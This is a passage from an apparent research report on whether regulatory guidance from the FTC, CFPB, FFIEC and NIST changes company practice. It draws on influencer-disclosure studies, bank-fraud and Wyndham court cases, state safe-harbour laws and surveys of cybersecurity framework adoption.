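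A former CFPB official told Parrillo that, in her experience, firms generally cared about the CFPB's views but little about the FTC's. She found that mortgage servicers, which answer to both agencies, followed the CFPB's guidance more. The FTC had only a few lawyers working on servicers, while the CFPB had whole units.

### David Vladeck's view

David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Parrillo that guidance is a very limited way to change what companies do. His example of outright fraud was debt settlement, in which companies charged people for help reducing their debts. The FTC sued about 25 of them, but the cases were "slogs" because staff had to prove each time that the conduct was illegal. The courts stopped some of the biggest operators, but the rest had a "pretty low" chance of getting caught, and many carried on. The fraudsters gave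 up only after the FTC completed a legislative rule that defined the illegal conduct and let the agency bring quick cases.

Large advertising agencies and retailers mostly keep to their industry's accepted standards. Vladeck thought that guidance could not raise those standards, because the FTC can usually win only against a company that falls below them. A guide that sets a higher standard therefore has little threat of a lawsuit behind it. Many small developers of phone apps would obey the law if they knew it, but they don't follow the FTC's cases, so suing one of them does not deter the others. He recommended outreach to these developers.

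Vladeck allowed one exception, the FTC's 2009 endorsement guidance, which covered people who promote products on social media. He said reputable companies changed their behaviour in response. The guidance introduced no new standard, because advertisers already accepted that the public should be able to recognise a paid endorsement. In his view, social media had temporarily disrupted this norm and the guidance restored it.

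### How often influencers disclose sponsorship

Influencers promote products for money in public posts, so researchers can observe their practice directly. The main studies have little or no data from before 2009, so they can't show how much the original guidance changed what influencers did. They can show whether influencers followed it later, as the FTC issued more detailed guidance and began to take brands to court.

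In the largest study, *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler collected more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 well-known brands. Only 773,393 carried a label such as #ad. To find unlabelled advertisements, they trained a classifier on the wording of labelled advertisements and ordinary posts. It marked 24 percent of the remaining posts as advertisements. Because it wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of ordinary posts and missed 10.8 percent of real advertisements, they adjusted the figure to 19.6 percent. On this estimate, influencers failed to disclose 96 percent of sponsored posts.

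The method assumes that hidden advertisements read like labelled ones, so unpaid fans who write like advertisers could inflate the count. Ershov and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier biased towards finding fewer advertisements, and still estimated that 82 percent of advertisements were undisclosed.

The FTC published guidance for social media advertisers in December 2015, and more specific versions in 2017 and 2019. Over the whole period, the average brand's share of sponsored posts without a disclosure fell only from 98.4 to 94.4 percent. The 2019 version advised influencers to put the disclosure at the start of a post. Only nine of the 268 brands, including Disney and Best Buy, shifted sharply toward doing this, and those nine also began disclosing far more of their sponsored posts. They tended to be older companies in traditional industries, the kind of firm Vladeck thought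 would respond, but most of the other brands were also well known.

Studies of YouTube have found more improvement. Many YouTube creators use affiliate links, which pay them a commission when a viewer buys something. In *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018), Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty found that only 1.82 percent of affiliate content on YouTube and 2.43 percent on Pinterest included the kind of explanation the FTC recommends. Most disclosures just used the words "affiliate link", which the FTC had advised against. In a later version, *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), they suggested that creators might not know about the guidelines, and noted that the FTC had only recently begun to enforce them.

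Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, examined 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. Among videos with affiliate links, the share that clearly met the FTC's standard rose from 5.5 percent before 2018 to 14.5 percent afterwards, while 65 percent still failed it. They counted only written disclosures in English, so they missed spoken ones. They also had no comparison group. The FTC had stepped up enforcement by 2018, and creators were turning to affiliate links as their advertising income became less reliable, so the guidance may explain little of the increase.

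Channels with more than a million subscribers did worst, at 10.8 percent. Under the earlier cost formula, famous creators should be more likely to comply because they are more likely to be caught. But disclosure may also cost them more if their income depends on seeming independent.

Direct warnings did not do much better. In April 2017 the FTC sent more than 90 letters reminding influencers and advertisers to disclose paid posts. Public Citizen's *Investigation Shows That FTC’s Reminder Letters Are Ineffective at Disclosing Paid Posts* (2017) covers six weeks of Instagram advertisements by the 46 influencers who had received letters. Of the 412 advertisements, 327 (79 percent) did not comply, and only one influencer complied fully. Public Citizen was campaigning for enforcement. It did not measure compliance before the letters, so some recipients may have improved. According to National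 Law Review, the FTC later sent a second warning to 21 of the recipients.

### What happened where courts were involved

A comparison between countries gives a better idea of what does change disclosure. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) covers about a million posts from 2010 to 2022 by 400 influencers, 100 from each of four countries. The table shows the share of all their posts that carried a disclosure.

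| Country | About 500,000 followers or fewer | More than 500,000 followers | Legal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 14.7% | Many court cases over hidden advertising |
| Netherlands | 1.4% | 1.1% | Same European law as Germany, no court rulings on influencers |
| United States | 1.4% | 2.1% | FTC guidance, with varying enforcement |
| Brazil | 1.2% | 3.3% | Industry guidelines since 2021 |

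Germany and the Netherlands are the most useful comparison because they have the same law on unfair practices. The Dutch advertising industry also had a detailed code for social media. But German influencers disclosed more than ten times as often as Dutch ones, which suggests the lawsuits mattered more than the text of the law or the code.

The figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. German influencers may simply advertise more, and some lower courts had held that influencers should label every post, so some labels probably appear on posts that nobody paid for. Bertaglia and colleagues looked for hidden advertisements by counting unlabelled posts that tagged a brand known to sponsor influencers. German accounts wrote about 10 percent of all posts in the study but only about 4 percent of these unlabelled posts, while both shares were about 14 or 15 percent for Dutch accounts. This supports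 the view that German influencers hid less advertising.

Sun and colleagues found that YouTube itself could also increase disclosure. Its shopping programme automatically adds the words "Earns commission" to products that a creator tags. In 2024, 61.9 percent of affiliate videos in a sample from this programme were clearly compliant, compared with about 13 percent in a more general sample. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted the automatic label as compliant. But the tool works because the label is automatic, so creators who use it do not have to know what the FTC expects.

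Advice from a company that pays creators may also help. Half of the 30 largest affiliate programmes published advice on disclosure. The rate of clear compliance was 11 percentage points higher in videos linked to those programmes than in videos linked to the others, after adjustment for video type and channel size. An affiliate programme can stop paying a creator, which is a more immediate threat than an FTC lawsuit.

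Vladeck's exception therefore looks doubtful for social media. He may be right that large advertising agencies changed their practices after 2009, because none of these studies measures the agencies' own conduct. But even if the guidance restored a norm, most influencers and the brands they promoted were not following it a few years later.

### How the FTC adds force to its guidance

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Its main alternative is to settle, with the company agreeing to a consent order. The two influencers behind CSGOLotto, a gambling website, accepted an order that bans them from presenting a paid endorser as an ordinary user. The order binds only those who signed it, but the FTC publishes the complaint and the terms, and other companies' lawyers study them to learn what the agency considers illegal. Hoofnagle's *Federal Trade Commission Privacy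 Law and Policy* (2016) calls the FTC's activities, mostly settlements, the most important regulation of information privacy in the United States. Courts may also consider this material, as one did when the hotel company Wyndham argued that it had no warning of what the law required.

Ben Wiseman, an FTC privacy official, told The Record that he believed companies were watching the agency's cases and adapting to them. He was well placed to hear from companies, but he also had an interest in believing that his cases worked.

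Consent orders commonly last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can face large fines. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. Privacy orders often require the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years, which is the closest the FTC comes to examining companies the way bank regulators examine banks.

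The FTC can also send a company a notice of penalty offences, which describes conduct the agency has found illegal in earlier cases. A company that receives the notice and then knowingly does the same thing can face a fine for its first offence. In October 2021, six months after the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers, the agency sent notices about endorsements to more than 700 companies. In 2023, it attached the same notice to letters warning trade associations and influencers of penalties of up to $50,120 per violation, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies and Influencers Over Disclosures in Posts*.

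If each post counted as a violation, an influencer with 40 undisclosed advertisements would risk a fine of about $2 million. But the notice does not raise the chance of detection, and the FTC relies mainly on consumer complaints to find violations. As of early 2025, Ershov and colleagues reported, the FTC had never fined an influencer and had fined only one brand, the diet tea seller Teami, for failing to disclose influencer advertising. Teami paid $1 million, roughly the price of four posts by a celebrity.

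The notices would make a good test of whether a higher penalty changes behaviour. The FTC published the names of the companies that received them and did not accuse those companies of wrongdoing. Researchers could compare disclosure by influencers who work for these companies with disclosure by those who work for similar companies that received no notice.

### Privacy officers

Research on corporate privacy departments gives a much more favourable picture of the FTC. In the mid-1990s, low-level managers usually handled privacy, and many companies had no privacy policies or ignored the ones they had. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the profession had named as leaders, and found that privacy had become a senior job at their companies. They credited the FTC's emergence as a privacy regulator for the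 change, along with privacy advocates, pressure from markets and the media, and the growth of the profession itself.

Their explanation depends on the vagueness of the FTC's standard. A company can't satisfy it just by getting consent on a form, because the FTC may ask whether the company used the data in ways customers would not expect. Those expectations change with each new product. A company that fears a case therefore needs someone who can predict what regulators and the public will object to, and who has the authority to change the product before release.

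Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They told Solove, a privacy law professor, that they had conducted more than 100 interviews. In their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they report that privacy management was strongest in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more precise, companies concentrated on compliance procedures. The study covered only five countries, and many other differences between them could explain this pattern.

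An example from Bamberger and Mulligan also shows how hard it is to isolate the FTC's influence. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, who went to prison. Several years later, the company fought US intelligence demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that the law had not changed, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more resources and authority. But Yahoo had also faced lawsuits, a congressional hearing and widespread condemnation in between, which could explain the change without FTC guidance.

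A senior privacy officer may also have little effect on the product. Waldman argues in *Designing Without Privacy* (2017) that these officers can't embed strong privacy norms in a company by themselves. For his later book, *Industry Unbound*, he conducted 125 interviews over four years and sat in on product design meetings. According to a review in Jotwell, he found that technology companies restrict the influence of their privacy staff and steer their work towards collecting more data. Observing design meetings is closer to measuring what companies do than interviewing privacy officers is, but companies that admit an observer may not be typical.

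Vladeck could be right, and so could Bamberger and Mulligan, because they described different companies and different kinds of pressure. Vladeck was asked about guidance alone, across whole industries that include firms that have never heard of the FTC. Bamberger and Mulligan studied some of the best-run privacy departments in the country, at companies that had reason to fear a published case, a 20-year order and the press. Guidance may have little effect on an app maker with three employees, but it may help a privacy officer at a large company win an internal argument, because the officer can point to what happened to a competitor.

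If this explanation is right, privacy practices should improve at large, visible companies after the FTC settles with a competitor, and change much less after it publishes guidance alone. Small companies should respond little to either. To test this, researchers would need to take a random sample of companies and measure what data their products collect and share, not how many privacy officers they employ.

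### AI claims, biometric data and algorithms

The FTC gave much of its early guidance on AI in blog posts. In 2020 and 2021 it advised companies to test their algorithms for discrimination and not to exaggerate what the algorithms could do. In a 2023 post it told advertisers to make sure that they could support their claims about AI and that their products actually used it. This was close to Vladeck's exception, since advertisers already needed evidence for factual claims.

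Some companies did not follow the advice. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed it was 53 percent accurate on general text. Workado accepted an order requiring it to have evidence for such claims. The case shows that the FTC would enforce the principle, but it does not show how many other companies corrected their advertisements after reading the posts.

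In May 2023 the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric information, such as images of faces and recordings of voices. The FTC warned that a company could be acting unfairly if it failed to assess the risks to consumers before collecting such data, check its suppliers, train its staff or monitor how well the technology worked. That December the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The case gave other retailers an example of what the FTC considered unfair, but it isn't evidence of how any company responded to the statement, because Rite Aid had used the system between 2012 and 2020.

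In 2025 the FTC removed several posts about AI that it had published under the previous administration, including one on the risk of harm to consumers, but Section 5 did not change. That December the agency also cancelled a 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, saying that the order burdened innovation. Companies that study settlements to learn what the FTC wants can therefore find them out of date after a year.

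No study comparable to the influencer studies seems to have measured how companies responded to the AI guidance or its removal. Researchers could use archived advertisements to check how often companies gave evidence for accuracy claims before and after the 2023 post, and whether the rate fell after the removals.

### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems and took comments until the end of the month. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier work on AI mostly concerned deceptive claims about what a product could do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy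 Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal extends deception to how a company designs its model.

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that scores job applicants, and adjusts the scores to reduce differences between racial groups. If employers expect the most accurate prediction of performance and the company doesn't tell them about the adjustment, the FTC could call this deceptive. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes this view even if the company was trying to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* says the company could avoid the problem by clearly and repeatedly telling customers what the model is designed to do.

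The claim about state law met strong objections. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), written before the proposal came out, argued that nothing in the text of Section 5 overrides state law. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, warned that the FTC had discussed the issue so briefly that it might mislead companies and courts. A company that stopped obeying a state law because of the proposal might have no defence if the state sued.

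The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the government decide which AI outputs were accurate enough. It also feared that such a vague document would let officials put improper informal pressure on AI developers (known as jawboning).

If Vladeck is right, the lawsuits the statement implies would be hard to win. Developers routinely adjust their models' outputs, so the FTC would be trying to change an accepted practice, and in each case it would have to prove what customers expected and how the company had misled them. A cautious developer would probably keep obeying the state law and add a disclosure, which costs little. Researchers could look for such disclosures in companies' terms of service and product pages. Suppose developers changed their models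 instead, even though a sentence of disclosure would have satisfied the FTC. Fear of a lawsuit would then be a poor explanation, and EFF's concern about informal pressure would look more plausible.

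## How courts and state laws use guidance

The FTC and the CFPB can pursue only a small share of the companies they oversee. Customers and business partners can often sue too, and they can cite an agency's guidance whether or not the agency enforces it. Guidance can enter a lawsuit in four ways:

- As evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm when it decides negligence. An expert witness may testify that careful firms follow a certain document and that the defendant did not. The judge decides whether the jury can hear this, and the jury decides how much it matters. A departure from guidance does not prove negligence by itself.
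- As proof of notice. A company may argue that it could not have known its conduct was illegal, and the other side can reply that an agency had published a warning.
- As a measure of "reasonable" security. Many contracts and statutes require reasonable precautions without listing them, so a court may look to guidance for the details.
- As a defence. Some statutes create a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard.

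### Thefts from online bank accounts

Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, the bank normally bears the loss when a thief orders a payment from a business's account. It can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable, considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. The bank does not have to offer the best security available.

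Article 4A does not say which login technology is good enough. In October 2005 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal bank regulators set common standards for examinations, published guidance on the subject. The regulators considered a password alone inadequate for high-risk transactions. They recommended adding a second kind of proof, such as a device the customer owns, or using other layers of security. They also told banks to adjust their security as threats changed.

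In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a theft from a small construction company in Maine. Patco used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll, and its largest payroll payment had been $36,635. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six payments totalling $588,851. Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, blocked or recovered $243,407.

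Ocean Bank had bought its login system to comply with the FFIEC guidance. The system gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000, and asked security questions if the score was above 750 or the payment exceeded a set amount. In 2008 the bank lowered that amount from $100,000 to $1, so Patco had to answer the questions for every payment. This gave malware that records keystrokes many more chances to capture the answers. Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. The first fraudulent one scored 790, but nobody at the bank reviewed it or called Patco.

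The court held that these failures together made the bank's security commercially unreasonable. The judges described the guidance when setting out the facts, but based their decision mainly on the bank's own choices, its knowledge of earlier frauds and the practice of other banks. Patco's expert had testified that all her other clients with the same product used manual reviews or another extra safeguard. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that the bank lost on this question even though its login technology fully complied with the guidance. The court did not decide who would finally pay, and sent the case back to consider whether Patco had duties of its own.

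The bank won a similar case two years later, the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010 after a virus infected an employee's computer. BancorpSouth required a password and checked whether the customer was using a recognised computer. It also offered "dual control", in which a second employee approves each payment from a separate login. Choice declined dual control when it opened the account and signed a waiver. It declined again in November 2009, after asking the bank about the kind of fraud that later succeeded.

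This time the judges called the guidance their "primary authority" on what similar banks generally did, and found that a password plus a recognised computer met its recommendation. But they accepted that criminals had since learned to imitate a customer's computer, so the methods recommended in 2005 might no longer have been enough. BancorpSouth had responded to the new threat by offering dual control. Choice therefore bore the loss, and the court allowed the bank to pursue a claim for its legal fees.

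Both banks had bought the kind of login technology that the regulators recommended, but BancorpSouth had offered protection against newer attacks, while Ocean Bank had weakened its system and ignored the warnings it produced. Following the guidance on login technology therefore helped a bank but was not enough. It is less clear how much weight the guidance would carry if a customer objected to it, because Choice and BancorpSouth had agreed that it supplied the standard.

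### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's security was so poor that it was an unfair practice under Section 5. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies which security measures the law required.

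The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). When a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a law, a company is entitled to have known that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The court accepted this position and interpreted the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. It had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

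The documents the judges cited included a 2007 FTC guidebook for businesses. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt software updates, and suggested that companies consider encrypting sensitive data. It warned that hackers first try a program's default password. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the username and password for a system made by Micros Systems were both "micros".

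The guidebook did not describe any of these measures as legally required, and the judges agreed that Wyndham could not have been certain of the FTC's interpretation from the guidebook alone. But they thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might be judged unfair. They also relied on the FTC's earlier complaints against other companies and on the repeated hacking of Wyndham. They did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled later that year.

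The judges acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied FTC complaints. When they asked how a company would have known to do that, the FTC's lawyer could say only that a careful general counsel pays attention to the agency. A court can therefore decide that documents gave a company notice even if nobody there had read them, in which case they could not have influenced what the company did.

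### State laws that reward following a framework

After Patco, a company could not be sure that following guidance would protect it. Ohio offered companies more certainty in 2018. Under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company sued by a customer over a data breach has a defence if it complied with its own written cybersecurity programme and designed that programme to "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework. *Section 1354.03* lists the frameworks, including NIST's. The defence covers claims such as negligence, but not breach of contract.

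The company has to prove that it qualifies for the safe harbor. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that this may be difficult, because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company may therefore have to pay experts to argue about whether its programme conformed to the framework.

Utah and Iowa later created similar defences. Connecticut's law offers weaker protection, since a business that followed a recognised framework can still lose a case but generally avoids punitive damages. In 2025 Texas gave similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

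Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026 and prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, also refers to NIST. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* gives a defence to companies that "substantially" comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework, but lawyers interpret it differently. DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance as a defence in itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says the defence covers only violations a company discovers itself, for instance through a risk review.

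A company that follows the NIST profile but first learns of a violation from the state attorney general would have a defence on DLA Piper's reading but not on the narrower one. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the reference to NIST appears in a list of ways a defendant "discovers a violation". But the sentence is badly drafted, and a court could disagree.

The Texas defence may not add much to a company's other protections. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes it, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The law also presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. A company could reasonably ignore the framework and wait to be notified of a violation. The defence is more valuable when the company cannot fix the problem, because the penalty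 is then $80,000 to $200,000 for a single violation and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI framework. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law removes the requirement for a risk management programme and, as Byte Back (2026) explains, replaces the old defence with a 60-day period to fix violations. That period is available only until 2030, and only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible.

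The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influenced a decision and, if the decision went against them, to give them a chance to have a human review it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on the details in August. Complying with the law does not excuse breaking any other law, and it contains no defence based on NIST's framework. A company that had built a NIST-based programme to qualify for the old defence therefore lost that benefit two years after legislators created it, although the programme might still help the company show a court that it had been careful.

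### What a defence is worth to a firm

The effect of a safe harbour can be estimated by comparing a company's expected losses with and without it. The invented figures below are for a retailer that holds customers' card details. They leave out any effect of a security programme on the chance of a breach, to isolate the legal effect.

| | No programme | Programme, no safe harbour | Programme and safe harbour |
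|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a lawsuit over a breach | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Legal costs | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of losing | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Damages if it loses | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $92,000 | $62,000 | $32,000 |

In the first column, the expected cost of a lawsuit is $2.3 million ($300,000 plus 40 percent of $5 million), and 4 percent of that is $92,000. The programme saves the retailer $30,000 a year even without a safe harbour, because its lawyers can use the programme as evidence of reasonable care. The safe harbour doubles the saving to $60,000.

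The retailer would adopt a programme costing $20,000 a year even without the safe harbour, and one costing $50,000 only with it. It would not adopt one costing $80,000 even with it. The law therefore changes the decision only for companies whose costs fall between $30,000 and $60,000, so a survey that counted every programme would overstate the law's effect.

The cost of proving conformity also matters. If it adds $250,000 to the legal costs of a case, the expected yearly loss under the safe harbour rises to $42,000. The programme then saves $50,000, exactly what it costs, and the retailer has no financial reason to adopt it. In practice, a good programme should also prevent some breaches, which would make it more valuable with or without a safe harbour.

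### Limits on the use of guidance in court

In January 2018 the Justice Department told its lawyers in civil enforcement cases not to use a company's failure to follow guidance as proof that it had broken the law. They could still use a document that explained an existing legal duty as evidence that the company knew about that duty. The department dropped the policy in 2021. It is unclear what limits now apply, because the Bondi memo of 2025 did not repeal the rule that the department had issued a few weeks earlier.

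Even in its strictest form, the policy restricted only the Justice Department. The FTC could still cite its guidebook in its own cases, and the policy would not have stopped Patco or a state attorney general from citing guidance.

The Supreme Court has also reduced the authority of agencies' legal interpretations. For 40 years, a doctrine called Chevron deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

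The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* to end *Chevron* deference mattered less for guidance than for regulations, because the Court had already held in 2000 that policy statements, agency manuals and similar documents did not qualify for it. The decision preserved a principle from 1944 that judges may give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. An interpretation carries more weight if the agency has held it consistently, so guidance that changes with each administration carries less. A separate doctrine of deference to agencies' interpretations of their own ambiguous regulations also survived, although the Court had narrowed it in 2019.

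*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) concerned unwanted advertising by fax. The Federal Communications Commission had interpreted the law on such faxes to exclude those received through an online service. The lower courts treated this interpretation, which favoured McKesson, as binding. The Supreme Court held that in a case like this, a trial court must interpret the law for itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

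The ruling makes lenient guidance less reliable for companies. Even if an agency announces that a practice is legal, a customer can sue and persuade a judge that the agency was wrong. Congress can protect companies from this risk by statute. The lending discrimination law, for example, protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official CFPB interpretation.

Neither Supreme Court decision prevents a court from using guidance as evidence. The judges in *Choice Escrow* used the FFIEC's guidance to find out which security measures banks generally used, which is a question of fact, and did not defer to the FFIEC on the meaning of Article 4A. In *Wyndham*, decided before *Loper Bright*, the judges refused to defer to the FTC. This made the company's position worse, because courts require less notice when they interpret a statute themselves than when they defer to an agency. If other courts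 follow this reasoning, *Loper Bright* may make it harder for companies to argue that they lacked notice.

Changes in deference may have little influence on companies' everyday decisions, since few of Parrillo's interviewees mentioned it.

### Whether fear of lawsuits changes practice

The court cases show that guidance can help determine who pays after something goes wrong. There is much less evidence that fear of liability makes companies more careful beforehand, and much of it is lawyers' advice. After *Patco*, for example, the law firm Dorsey (2012) told commercial bankers that the decision required them to examine their contracts and procedures. This advice doesn't show how many banks did so, and law firms have an incentive to give such warnings because worried clients bring them business.

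Ocean Bank itself began to review high-risk payments by hand in late 2009, and it later adopted a policy of calling customers about unusual ones. Patco had sued that September, so the lawsuit may have contributed. But thieves had just taken more than half a million dollars from a customer's account, after at least two earlier frauds, and that alone could explain the change. The appeals court's ruling came more than two years later, so it cannot have been a cause.

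The effect of lawsuits is hard to isolate among banks, because bank examiners use the same guidance as courts. Ocean Bank had its new login system in place by January 2007, more than two years before Patco sued. Pressure from examiners more likely led to that purchase than fear of a court case.

The best evidence that litigation changes practice is the gap Bertaglia and colleagues found between German and Dutch influencers. But the German cases enforced a binding law, so they do not show that companies follow guidance because a court might use it as evidence.

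Ohio's law could provide a better test. Most companies it covers have no examiner, and the law gave them a new legal reason to follow a framework without requiring it. Researchers could compare businesses that operate only in Ohio with similar businesses in a neighbouring state that has no such law, before and after 2018. They would need to measure security from the outside, for example by scanning for software with known flaws, instead of counting written programmes. They would also have to leave out national companies, because these usually run one security programme for every state.

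## NIST frameworks with and without a government contract behind them

Courts and some state laws give companies a reason to follow NIST's frameworks, but NIST itself regulates nobody. The federal government has made a few of its documents a condition of selling to it, so researchers can observe NIST's advice both with and without a customer behind it. Five documents matter most:

- The Cybersecurity Framework, first published in February 2014, sorts security work into broad "functions": identify what needs protecting, protect it, detect attacks, respond to them and recover. NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024. Each organisation decides how far to go under each heading.
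- The Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63) cover passwords and other ways of logging in. NIST writes them for government systems, but many private organisations have copied them.
- SP 800-171 lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 2, which defence contracts use, has 110 of them.
- The Secure Software Development Framework (2022) describes how to build software with fewer flaws, for example by controlling who can change the code.
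- The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends ways to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024.

### What organisations say about the Cybersecurity Framework

The consultancy Gartner estimated that 30 percent of US organisations used the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015, and predicted 50 percent by 2020. The government has struggled to produce its own figure. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, into 16 sectors, each with one or two lead agencies. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that by November 2021, the lead agencies had determined how far organisations had adopted the framework in only three sectors, and had not tried to do so in nine others.

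The attempts that fell short show that surveys of stated adoption can be weak evidence. The Energy Department polled 145 cybersecurity experts from 77 companies, and 71 percent of those who answered reported using the framework, most of them alongside the department's own model. Some companies had more than one expert in the poll, and companies that employ such experts are more likely than most to use a framework. The department also counted 2,253 downloads of a related toolkit, but downloading the toolkit doesn't show that anyone used it.

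The Department of Homeland Security surveyed small and medium-sized technology businesses in 2019. Of the 100 that replied, 63 said they used the framework, alone or with other standards. The department hoped to learn about eight sectors, each with thousands of businesses, but no sector had more than 40 respondents. The Agriculture Department sent a request to about 350 food sector representatives and got too few answers to use.

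Even for the three successes, the evidence is weaker than it appears. For the defence sector, the Pentagon counted contracts that contained a clause requiring SP 800-171, which doesn't show whether contractors complied. For government facilities, officials reviewed 96 federal agencies that a presidential order had told to use the framework, and judged 71 of them to be at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of it.

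The EPA found that 146 of 264 eligible water utilities had adopted the framework, in a country with roughly 50,000 community water systems. Those 146 increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32 percent, but the EPA had no comparison group, and all of them had asked for a free technical assessment. They were probably more motivated than most utilities, and the assessors' help may have contributed more to the increase than the framework did.

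Companies look much worse in sales data. In *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset*, Hajizada, Adams and Moore (2024) used a commercial database of the security products installed at about 450,000 companies in 2022. They assigned each type of product to one of the framework's five original functions. Only 2.4 percent of all companies, and 6.4 percent of those with 500 or more employees, had a product for every function.

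These figures are probably too low. The database relies on surveys and misses some products, and a company can meet parts of the framework with staff and procedures instead of software. Only 3.7 percent of companies had a product under "identify", but many others may list their computers in a spreadsheet. Still, a very large amount of data would have to be missing to explain why these figures differ so much from surveys in which most respondents say they use the framework. The difference more likely arises because "using" the framework can mean anything from consulting it once to organising a security programme around it.

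### Password rules

Passwords allow a better test, because anyone can open an account on a website and see which passwords it accepts. In 2004 NIST recommended complicated passwords and regular changes. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) reports that federal agencies, companies and universities largely followed this advice. NIST later reversed it, which helps researchers tell old policies from new ones.

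By 2017 research had shown that people respond predictably to password rules. Someone who must add a capital letter, a number and a symbol to "password" is likely to choose "Password1!", and someone who must change it every 90 days will often change only a digit. NIST therefore advised organisations to stop requiring particular types of character or routine password changes. It recommended instead that they require at least eight characters and reject passwords that are common or known to have leaked.

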